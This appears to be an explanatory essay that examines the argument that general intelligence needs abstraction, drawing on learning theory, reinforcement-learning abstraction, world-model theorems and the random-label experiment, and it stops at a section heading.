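# Abstraction and conceptual understanding as requirements for general intelligence: what machine learning theory and experiments show

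## The argument and the terms it uses

An abstraction is a representation that drops detail while keeping what a given class of questions requires. A street map is one: it leaves out the trees and the colour of the houses and keeps which roads meet. A concept is an abstraction that its owner can apply to new instances and combine with other concepts. Some researchers hold that general intelligence depends on forming and reusing concepts, that learning theory does not explain how training could produce them, and that AI is therefore further from general capability than its rising test scores suggest. General capability here means being able to do, or to learn to do, nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Many writers call a machine with that ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In steps, the argument runs:

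1. First premise: General intelligence requires forming and reusing abstractions.
2. Second premise: Current learning theory neither explains nor guarantees that training produces such abstractions.
3. Third premise: Current AI systems do not form or use abstractions well enough for general intelligence.
4. Forecast step: General capability is therefore far off.

The intuition behind the argument is easy to share. A child hears the word "inside" a few times, for example about a toy in a box and milk in a cup. Before long the child can say that a letter is inside an envelope, and expects the toy to move with the box when somebody carries it away. Another learner might have stored the same cases as a list that pairs toys with boxes and milk with cups. Questions about milk and cups would not distinguish the two learners, but a question about the envelope would, because the list doesn't cover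 it.

A similar pair appears in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Alice, who is new in town, memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. In these terms, the second premise is that we cannot tell from theory whether training will produce a system like Alice or one like Beth, and the third is that today's AI systems are too much like Alice.

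### How a machine learns

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another and the parameters set the strength of the connections. Developers train the function on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples are often inputs paired with the desired answers. Developers also choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's error on an example into a number. During training, the computer repeatedly runs some examples through the model, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent.

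A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text is "the letter is inside the" and the next word is "envelope". The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "envelope". If training raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 2.3 to about 0.7. The formula includes nothing about containers, and people disagree about whether the parameters come to hold anything like the concept "inside" as training lowers the loss.

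An agent is a system that acts, observes what happens and acts again in pursuit of a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), listed its parts for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. A policy picks the action, a value function estimates how well things are going, perception identifies the agent's situation, and a model of the world predicts the result of each action. Many of today's agents are built more simply, around a language model in a harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes and gives it tools. The machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever described the simplest way to train them in an interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. It gets a grade only at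 the end, and that grade serves as the training signal for every step.

Learning theory adds an idealisation, which is that the examples all come from one probability distribution, the training distribution. Picture a machine that deals out examples, some of them often and others almost never. In the notation of György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, θ stands for the parameters, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and μ for the distribution. Training lowers the average loss on the n examples in hand:

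Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(Z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(Zₙ, θ)]

What the developer wants is a low expected loss on a fresh example from the same source:

L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from μ

A model generalises when it does well on examples outside its training data. The second formula covers only the mildest case, in which the new examples come from the same source as the training data. Inputs or tasks from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution, and they can differ from the training data slightly or greatly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arranged these kinds of generalisation on a scale. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many similar photographs, is "local" generalisation. A robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee shows "broad" generalisation. "Extreme" generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract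 features with anything met before. This last kind makes the first premise appealing, because if two tasks share only abstract features, it is hard to see how learning could transfer between them without an abstraction.

It is often unclear where on the scale a language model's success belongs. Developers have trained these models on so much text that, as Sutton complained to Patel, outsiders have to guess what a model's training data included. Chollet adds that a task can be new to a system but familiar to its builders, who may have put their own knowledge of the task into the design.

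### Where the argument came from

AI researchers have wanted machines to form abstractions since the field began. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, said they would try to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". Doubts about whether neural networks could do this are also old. The best-known statement is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the theory that the mind is a network of simple units with no structured symbols. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they thought only mental representations with reusable parts could explain why. They made no forecast about machines, and they allowed that a network could implement a system of structured symbols.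 In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues turned the criticism into advice for engineers. They contrasted recognising patterns with building causal models that explain what one sees, and they wanted machines to combine old ideas into new ones and to get better at learning itself. They were fairly hopeful that future neural networks would do some of this. Chollet focused on how to measure intelligence. He argued that unlimited training data can produce skill at any fixed task, so such skill alone reveals little about intelligence, and a fair test has to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers know. In 2021 Mitchell still wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions, such as the concept of a "bridge", which people easily extend from the Golden Gate to the bridge of a song or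 a bridge loan. Her judgement was about the systems of 2021 and is not evidence about those of 2026.

### Two readings of the second premise

The complaint that learning theory is missing something about abstraction can mean two different things, and people tend to confuse them when they talk about "understanding" without defining it.

On one reading, the argument is that machines need abstractions and the theory gives no reason to expect that training will supply them. György and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the statistical approach guarantees good results only on average, and only on distributions close to that of the training data. The earlier example of the child shows why that might matter. The rule "one thing encloses another" and the list of boxes and cups fit the cases heard so far equally well, so a low loss doesn't distinguish between them. Which one the learner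 adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data.

Sutton makes a much stronger claim than the DeepMind one. Sutton told Patel that where many solutions fit, some of which generalise well and some badly, "there's nothing in the algorithms that will cause them to generalize well". When modern networks do generalise, Sutton credits researchers, who try one representation after another until they find one that transfers. If there is merely no guarantee of generalisation, training may still have a helpful inductive bias that nobody has proved. Sutton claims that training has no such bias of its own, which experiments could support or refute because it concerns how networks behave in practice.

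The DeepMind paper's argument also differs somewhat from the second premise. The paper is about deduction, and it calls for exact learning, which means learning a rule so that it is right on every valid input, not only on average. Exact learning is closely related to having an abstraction, but it is not the same thing. A pocket calculator adds correctly on every input it accepts, and few people would say it has the concept of number.

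The other reading is that scientists may be using the wrong vocabulary when they try to understand intelligence in terms of loss, parameters and distributions, regardless of how the machines work. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about minds. Science gives different accounts of quarks, rocks and galaxies, so anyone who argues about the structure of the mind has to specify which level they mean. They meant the level at which inner states represent things in the world, and they held that a description of units and connections could be entirely right and still leave open how the representations fit together.

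*If Anyone Builds It* says that there is no mature formal theory of generality. It loosely describes a more general mind as one that predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but it offers no way of measuring environments and challenges that would turn this description into a definition. Formal proposals exist, including a definition of "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, but none has won general acceptance. Chollet wrote in 2019 that there was still no scientific consensus around any single definition of intelligence.

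Either reading could be true without the other. Training might reliably produce abstractions that nobody has a good theory of, as has roughly always been the case with human brains. Or scientists might develop an excellent theory of abstraction and use it to prove that some popular training method doesn't produce any. The two readings also depend on different evidence, since a model's success on unfamiliar tasks is relevant to the claim about machines but brings scientists little closer to a theory. The claim about scientists is fairly easy to grant, but it doesn't establish that there is something machines cannot do.

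### What each part leaves open

The lack of a proof that systems form abstractions does not show that they fail to form them. No theory of generality guided natural selection, yet it produced people who can build moon rockets from ancestors who, as *If Anyone Builds It* remarks, rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. A proof that training must fail would be stronger evidence, and György and colleagues have a result in that direction. They consider a very simple kind of rule, which adds up weighted yes-or-no inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold. They prove that even for these rules, a statistical learner will pick up a shortcut instead, unless someone has carefully fitted both the learner and the distribution to the task or the number of examples is extremely large. These exceptions matter because developers of large models put a great deal of effort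 into tailoring and data.

The third premise therefore depends on tests of actual systems, and those go out of date. For example, György and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that GPT-4 solved 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems. They concede that newer models often fix the reported faults, but reply that people keep discovering new faults of the same kind. That was reasonable to say in June 2025, but it has to be checked again with each generation of models. Good scores do not settle the matter in the systems' favor either. In February 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that benchmarks isolate narrow competencies and strip away real-world context, so success on them does not entail general intelligence.

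The argument needs the first premise here too, because without it a system could be poor at abstraction and still reach general capability another way, for instance through training so broad that little remains unfamiliar. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel took it as obvious that models already surpass the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and asked whether they also do so at learning. Sutskever thought that people probably still have the better way of learning.

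The remaining step, the forecast, depends on the premise that the missing ingredient will take a long time to find, which the numbered argument does not include. Sutskever accepts something close to the third premise, saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yet when Patel asked how long it would be until a system could learn as well as a human and then become superhuman, Sutskever answered 5 to 20 years. He takes the existence of people as proof that such learning is possible.

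Expert doubt about present methods does not supply the missing premise either. In a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (quoted in the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*). Someone can hold that view of current methods and still expect a better method next year. Shortfalls can also shrink quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning in entirely new environments, was still new in March 2026, when Chollet introduced it on the podcast Lightcone (2026). By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

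Another forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, comes closer to stating the forecast step explicitly. It defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems like a human and as competently. It lists generalisation among six problems that stand in the way, and says AGI is as far off as the time needed to solve each of them. It adds that this time is hard to predict because progress in basic science is hard to predict. If so, a forecast should cover a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

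## What an abstraction is, and whether general intelligence needs one

An abstraction drops detail and keeps what a class of questions requires. Researchers have several exact definitions that, unlike this one, provide a way to check whether a particular summary has kept enough. These definitions give the same answer in easy cases but different answers in harder ones, as a toy world can show.

A robot stands on a floor of nine tiles, three by three. It can try to step north, south, east or west, and it stays put when a wall blocks it. Every step that ends on the north-east tile, where the charger is, earns one point. Twelve panels line the walls, and after each step every panel turns red or blue at random. Only the robot's tile matters for earning points, but a full description also gives the colour of all twelve panels, so this world has 9 × 2¹² = 36,864 states.

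### Three exact definitions

In reinforcement learning, a state abstraction sorts states into groups and lets the agent treat each group as a single state. Write φ(s) for the group that contains state s, R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that a leads from s to s′. A strict standard requires that whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the following hold for every action a and every group C:

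R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), with both sums running over the states s′ in C

In words, merged states must give the same rewards and lead to the same merged states. For example, consider two states with the robot on the centre tile, one with all panels red and the other with all panels blue. A step north from either state earns nothing and leads with equal probability to any of 4,096 states, all with the robot on the north-middle tile. Both sums are therefore 1 for that tile's group and 0 for the others, so the two starting states can share a group. The same reasoning reduces the 36,864 states to nine groups. Grouping by colour would fail because it would put the centre tile together with the tile just west of the charger, where a step east earns a point.

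Exact matches are rare outside toy worlds. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) loosens the standard by weighting each mismatch by how often the agent visits the states involved. The states of an endless corridor with a reward at one end then fall into two groups, "there" and "not there yet", if the agent keeps walking towards the reward. If the agent always walks the other way, all the states could fall into one group.

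Causal abstraction adds a tougher test. An intervention is an outside change that forces some part of the world into a chosen condition, for example lifting the robot onto the centre tile. Let M be the detailed model of the world, M* the small one, τ the map that summarises detailed states, and ω the map that translates interventions on M into interventions on M*. The small model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

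τ(M after i) = M* after ω(i)

Intervening and then summarising has to give the same result as summarising and then intervening. For example, if we put the robot on the centre tile, paint every panel red, let the robot step north and then ignore the colours, the result is "north-middle tile". In the nine-state model, which leaves out the colours, the intervention is just "put the robot on the centre tile", and a step north gives the same result.

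To see what this adds, suppose the two panels beside the charger are always red and the other ten are always blue. A summary that records only whether the robot has a red panel beside it then identifies the charger tile perfectly. But if somebody paints those two panels blue, the charger still works and the summary can no longer be used to identify its tile. Observing the world without changing it could not have revealed this fault.

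Two-part description length measures economy instead. It adds the number of bits needed to state a rule to the number needed to list its exceptions, and the best rule is the one with the smallest total. For the robot, a table of where each step leads from each state has 147,456 entries. Naming one of nine tiles takes four bits, so the table takes 589,824 bits. A table that ignores colour has 36 entries and takes 144 bits, plus a short note that colours don't matter. If a faulty sensor recorded ten steps wrongly, each exception would take 18 bits to locate and 4 to correct, raising the total to only 364 bits plus the note. The figures depend on the language used to write the rules, and a short rule can still be causally wrong, as "red means charger" is in the altered world. Learning theorists also use description length to bound a learner's errors.

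All these definitions depend on what the abstraction is for. If the robot earned its points for stopping beside a blue panel, the nine-state summary would leave out information the robot needed.

### What abstraction is not

An abstraction is something a system can reason with directly. A zip file of the robot's records is compressed, but it isn't an abstraction, because it keeps every wall colour and has to be unpacked before anyone can work out the next step from it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They think the best evidence comes from a system that works directly on the compressed variables and makes better inferences by doing so.

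Abstraction also differs from memorising categories, although the boundary is not sharp. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews several theories from cognitive science of how people store concepts. A concept might be a definition, a prototype (a typical case to which others are more or less similar) or a set of remembered examples. So a person or machine that stores examples may still have a concept, as long as they can use the examples to judge something new. The review also separates forming a general scheme from examples, applying it to further situations, and adapting it to a new context (analogy), none of which a list of labelled photographs does on its own.

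A concept differs from its dictionary definition. In a classic experiment by the linguist William Labov, which Ilievski and colleagues mention, people could call the same cup-like object a bowl when they imagined soup in it and a vase when they imagined flowers. People who do this easily can usually put only part of the concept into words. Conversely, some pupils can recite a definition but fail to apply it in an exercise.

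### Whether behaviour can establish understanding

Understanding a rule means being able to use it in the several ways that grasping it should allow, beyond one kind of test question. But a machine might answer even a wide variety of questions without understanding, as the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 with an imagined machine. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line from it. It talks as well as a person for the whole hour, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

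Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table would need replies for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not refute Block, whose point was about what understanding is, but it does affect what we can infer from a test. If we know that a machine's memory is far too small to hold the answers, a broad run of correct answers shows that the machine exploits regularities, though these may be many narrow ones rather than a few general ones. We learn much less from a narrow test. The robot's table of 147,456 entries would fit on the cheapest memory chip, so a perfect record on the nine tiles would not show that the robot had merged any states.

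### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues treat economy as central to intelligence. They start from coarse-graining, which means replacing many fine-grained variables with a few that still predict what happens. For example, an engineer who studies the flow of water uses its pressure and total mass and ignores the position of every molecule. These variables screen off the molecular details, meaning that adding those details would barely improve the prediction.

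Krakauer and colleagues apply this to the common claim that abilities "emerge" as language models grow. In one example they cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. They would not call this jump emergent unless the network also contained a new coarse-grained representation that accounted for the performance. Emergent intelligence requires more. The system must use coarse-grainings internally across a broad range of problems and be able to adapt one to a new problem with a small change, as physicists did when they carried the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot adapt any of them to a new problem.

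By this standard, the three authors thought in September 2025 that language models had at best emergent capabilities, and that even the evidence for those was incomplete. For example, a network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal picture of the board, but another study described what it had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". They contrasted this with an experiment in which monkeys and people learned pairs of arbitrary symbols whose correct pairing depended on a hidden context. Both species slowly developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer the context, and people could also acquire it within minutes from a spoken explanation. The authors wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

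If intelligence means doing more with less, then the first premise (that general intelligence requires forming and reusing abstractions) is close to true by definition. But this doesn't show that AI needs abstractions to be generally capable, because general capability isn't defined by how few resources a system uses. Krakauer and colleagues grant that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative, so a machine could lack intelligence in their sense and still do most people's jobs. Ruling that out requires showing that brute force can't do those jobs.

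### The argument from finite memory

The best reason to think general intelligence needs abstraction is that an agent with finite memory can face an unlimited number of situations. Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate this with the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an endless grid towards a hidden goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got warmer or colder. With four possible moves and two possible signals at each step, there are 8⁵⁰ possible histories after 50 steps, or about 10⁴⁵. The agent cannot store a separate entry for each. Any machine with finite memory has finitely many internal states, so it has to treat some different histories as the same.

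That follows from counting alone, and an agent that forgot everything would satisfy it too. It is harder to merge the right histories. Mustakim and Lehnert built dictionaries that listed good moves for every recent stretch of history an agent could meet when it started within three steps of the goal, then started the agent 50 steps away. An agent that remembered only the last one or two steps did badly because it could not tell which way to go. Remembering four steps worked much better. With more than four, performance fell again, because the longer histories were tied to positions near the original starting points, and the dictionary lacked many of the histories the agent met on the longer journey. In a second task, a sign at the start of a corridor showed whether to go left or right. Remembering only the sign was enough for a corridor of any length, but a dictionary of full histories soon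 did no better than chance.

These experiments are a fair test of dictionaries but a somewhat unfair test of neural networks. The agent moved at random when an entry was missing, whereas a neural network always computes an answer from the features a new input shares with old ones, and that answer may be right. The researchers also chose the abstractions by hand and left open how an agent could learn them. The argument shows that a competent agent with limited memory in an open-ended world must ignore many differences, and that they must be the right ones. It doesn't show that the resulting groups must be few, or that the same groups must be useful in several tasks.

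### Two theorems about world models

The memory argument concerns what an agent must leave out. Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what it must retain.

The earlier one, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), deals with an agent that makes a single decision which does not alter the environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent knows which intervention has changed the environment and must then achieve low regret without retraining. Regret is the shortfall in expected payoff compared with the best possible policy. The agent's regret must be low under every "local" intervention, meaning any change to a variable that is made regardless of the other variables' values, and under every random mixture of such changes.

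Under these assumptions, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the network of causes behind the payoff, along with its probabilities. The observer looks for the point at which the decision changes. Suppose that treating a patient gains one point if the patient is ill and loses one if not, so a good doctor treats when the chance of illness is above 0.5. An observer who does not know the share p of ill patients tells the doctor that, with probability q, an earlier drug has cured the whole ward. The chance of illness is then (1 − q)p. If the doctor stops treating once q passes 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. Richens and Everitt prove that, if the agent is optimal, an observer can recover the full causal model this way for almost all decision tasks of this kind. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion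 to the regret, and may miss weak causal links. They expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

The later theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, whose probabilities stay fixed over time. The agent receives goals made of up to n stages, such as "reach this state, then take that action", and some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each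 transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the robot's centre tile is wet, a step north might work 80% of the time. An observer can offer the robot a goal with two branches. The robot can aim for at most k successful steps in 100 tries or for more than k, and its first move shows which it chose. A competent robot picks the likelier branch, so its choice switches when k is near 80, and the observer can estimate the probability without seeing a step north. With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 stages, the formula bounds the error at about 0.06. Goals a hundred times as long reduce that bound to about 0.006. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this sort can leave the probabilities entirely undetermined.

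The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is very strong, perhaps stronger than necessary. In a test world with 20 states and five actions, every agent the researchers trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a good model from these agents, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires good performance only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and worlds that agents see only in part. The
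 extension to partly seen worlds is a little strange because its goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may know nothing about the hidden states.

On the first premise, these results show that generality, so defined, requires a great deal of information about the world, but not that the information takes the form of an abstraction. Both theorems hold regardless of how the agent works inside, so a gigantic lookup table like Block's would also "contain" a world model if its entries were good enough. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. Encoding some information about the world is also easy. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy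 that is optimal for just one goal holds n log m bits about a world with n states and m actions. For nine tiles and four directions that is 18 bits, the space needed to write down one move per tile.

The model need not be compact either. The goals in the 2025 theorem can mention any state, including "centre tile with all panels red". A robot that was good at long enough goals of this kind would have to encode how the panels behave, which is the detail that a useful abstraction of the charging task drops. In Nayebi's theorems, the tasks determine which histories an agent's memory must keep separate. It cannot merge two histories that call for opposite confident predictions, but it can keep any number of useless distinctions. Nayebi shows that two successful agents must sort histories in the same way, up to relabelling, but only by assuming that neither keeps more distinctions than the tasks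 require. Without that assumption, a machine's groupings need not resemble a person's.

The largest gap is reuse in other environments. The 2025 theorem applies within a single environment. The 2024 theorem allows the environment to change, but only through changes to a fixed set of variables. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Even so, a robot could satisfy both theorems on a floor of nine tiles and be unable to find its way on one with ten thousand, where the rule "a step north moves you one row up unless there is a wall" would work just as well.

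### The objection from culture

Another objection to the first premise is that one person alone is not very general. The engineers who sent astronauts to the moon relied on calculus, metallurgy and colleagues who had built rockets before. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success far more to inherited know-how than to individual cleverness. Even the human ability to learn from a few examples is less impressive than it looks, because, as Ilievski and colleagues note, it draws on a lifetime's experience of how the world behaves. On this view, generality comes mostly from rich and varied data, and a fairly ordinary learner with enough of it could become general without any special faculty of abstraction.

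The usual reply is that much of what culture hands down consists of abstractions. Krakauer and colleagues describe cultural evolution as passing on ever more compact symbols and procedures. For example, a pupil who learns long division on small numbers can then divide large ones that neither the pupil nor the teacher has seen. Nobody could pass on that ability as a list of worked answers. The pupil still has to learn the method and apply it to new numbers, even though someone else invented it.

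I find the reply convincing about reuse but much less so about formation. Inherited methods are of little use to a learner who cannot apply them to new cases, so general capability seems to require reusing abstractions. But a community can divide the work of forming them among many people and generations, and most members may never contribute a new one. The objection also succeeds against the idea of a single general faculty, since a learner might pick up thousands of separate abstractions, each in its own field, by ordinary means.

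The same division makes the abilities of language models hard to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues observe that the more information about the world language already contains, the weaker the case that a model trained on it has produced something new. A model that applies Newton's laws correctly to an unfamiliar problem has reused an abstraction, but this does not show that its training could have led it to those laws from only a record of the planets' positions.

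## What learning theory proves about data like the training data

Learning theory does offer guarantees, and the simplest takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a learner has to look at pictures of two objects and decide whether one is inside the other. It has n examples with correct answers, and it chooses from a finite set H of rules that somebody fixed before seeing the examples. Write |H| for the number of rules in the set, and δ for the risk of an unlucky sample that we are willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all n examples has an error rate on new examples of at most

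(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

To prove this, we call a rule bad if its error rate is above some number ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

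With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound depends on the size of H. If H contains the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules that take 1,000 bits to write down, ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) adds 4.6. Dividing by 100,000 gives a bound of about 0.7% on the error rate. The bound is this low even with roughly 10³⁰¹ rules because a rule that errs 0.7% of the time has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁴ of fitting the whole sample by luck. If H instead contains every lookup table of 100,000 bits, ln|H| is about 69,315 and the bound is about 69%. This guarantee is useless, since tossing a coin would be wrong only 50% of the time. A table with one bit per example can record any set of answers, so fitting the sample is no evidence that the table will be right on new examples.

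The guarantee assumes that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If all the training pictures were taken in kitchens, the 0.7% applies only to new kitchen pictures.

Description length connects the theory to abstraction. A rule of 1,000 bits is too short to store 100,000 answers, so if it fits them all, it is almost certainly using some regularity. "One thing encloses the other" is a rule of that sort. But the theorem applies only once somebody has found a rule that fits. It doesn't imply that H contains one, or that training would find it. A low error rate also doesn't show that the rule matches the concept, because the same guarantee holds for a shortcut that happens to work for pictures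 from this source, such as "there is a box".

Short descriptions lead to good error bounds only indirectly, because there are few short rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the bound depends on the set of rules, not on what each rule is like. If H consisted of a million gigantic lookup tables and one of them happened to fit 100,000 examples, its error bound would be about 0.02%.

A refinement lets each rule pay for its own length. In the version that Wilson (2025) presents in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the user spreads a total weight of 1 over all the rules in advance, and P(h) is the weight of rule h. A natural choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit of length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

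true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This version also covers rules that make some mistakes in training, but the square root raises the margin for a 1,000-bit rule from about 0.7 to about 5.9 percentage points.

### Infinite sets of rules, and no free lunch

Many useful sets of rules are infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a chart, and each rule is a straight line that separates the good fruit from the bad. There are infinitely many such lines, so counting them does not help.

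The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the rules are straight lines that separate good mangoes from bad ones on a chart. Three mangoes that form a triangle can be labeled in eight ways, and some line produces each of them. For four mangoes at the corners of a square, no line can put one diagonal pair on the good side and the other pair on the bad side. Every other arrangement of four also has a labeling that no line can produce, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. The central theorem of the field is that a large enough sample makes the training error of every rule a reliable guide to its true error, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. For example, the sine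 curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

No guarantee of this kind can cover all possible rules at once. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show this by averaging over all possible rules. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen what the lamp does for six of the eight settings. If every possible wiring is equally likely, the lamp has a one-half probability of being on in each of the two remaining settings, regardless of what it did in the other six. On those two settings, a learner that predicts from a pattern in the first six therefore does no better, on average, than one that predicts the opposite.

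The theorem establishes that a learner needs an inductive bias that suits its world. It doesn't prove that no machine can be a general learner, because it treats all wirings as equally likely, and hardly any of them have a pattern. Of all the ways to answer 100,000 yes-or-no questions, fewer than one in 2⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ can be described in 1,000 bits or less. A typical world under that assumption would be noise, and people couldn't learn anything in it either.

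That bias need not be specific to one kind of data. Wilson notes that engineers once built separate kinds of network for images, text and tables, and now use the transformer, the design behind most language models, for nearly everything. This may work partly because different kinds of data resemble one another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) mention that word frequencies follow a similar law in many languages, and that researchers routinely model both images and text as parts nested within larger parts.

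### The random-label experiment

Theorists used to explain the success of neural networks by some form of limited capacity. The networks had many parameters, but perhaps their design or training restricted them to a manageable set of rules. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They replaced all the training labels with random ones to destroy the pattern in the data, then trained standard image networks on the photographs without changing any settings.

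The networks learned the random labels. One with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training data whether the labels were true or random. On test photographs, it scored about 86% after training on the true labels and 9.8% after training on the random ones, about the 10% expected from guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. The networks also fitted labels attached to pictures of pure noise.

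This was a serious problem for the older explanations. VC dimension depends on which rules a network can represent, so it is the same for true and random labels. Those rules evidently include lookup tables for the whole training set, so the bound is worthless in both cases, even though the network generalised well with the true labels. A rough calculation using the finite-set formula, with 32 bits per parameter and 50,000 training photographs, bounds the error at about 73,000%. Another explanation, uniform stability, relied on how little replacing one example changes a trained network, but it too ignores the labels. Regularisation, the measures developers add to discourage complicated solutions, did not explain much either. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off, test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%.

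The experiment has mixed implications for the second premise, that theory neither explains nor guarantees abstraction. The same network can learn either a lookup table or something that generalises, so its design doesn't guarantee generalisation. But networks trained on true labels did generalise, although a lookup table would have fitted the training data equally well. Networks of this kind must therefore have a helpful bias, which the older theory didn't explain.

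### How a perfect fit can be harmless

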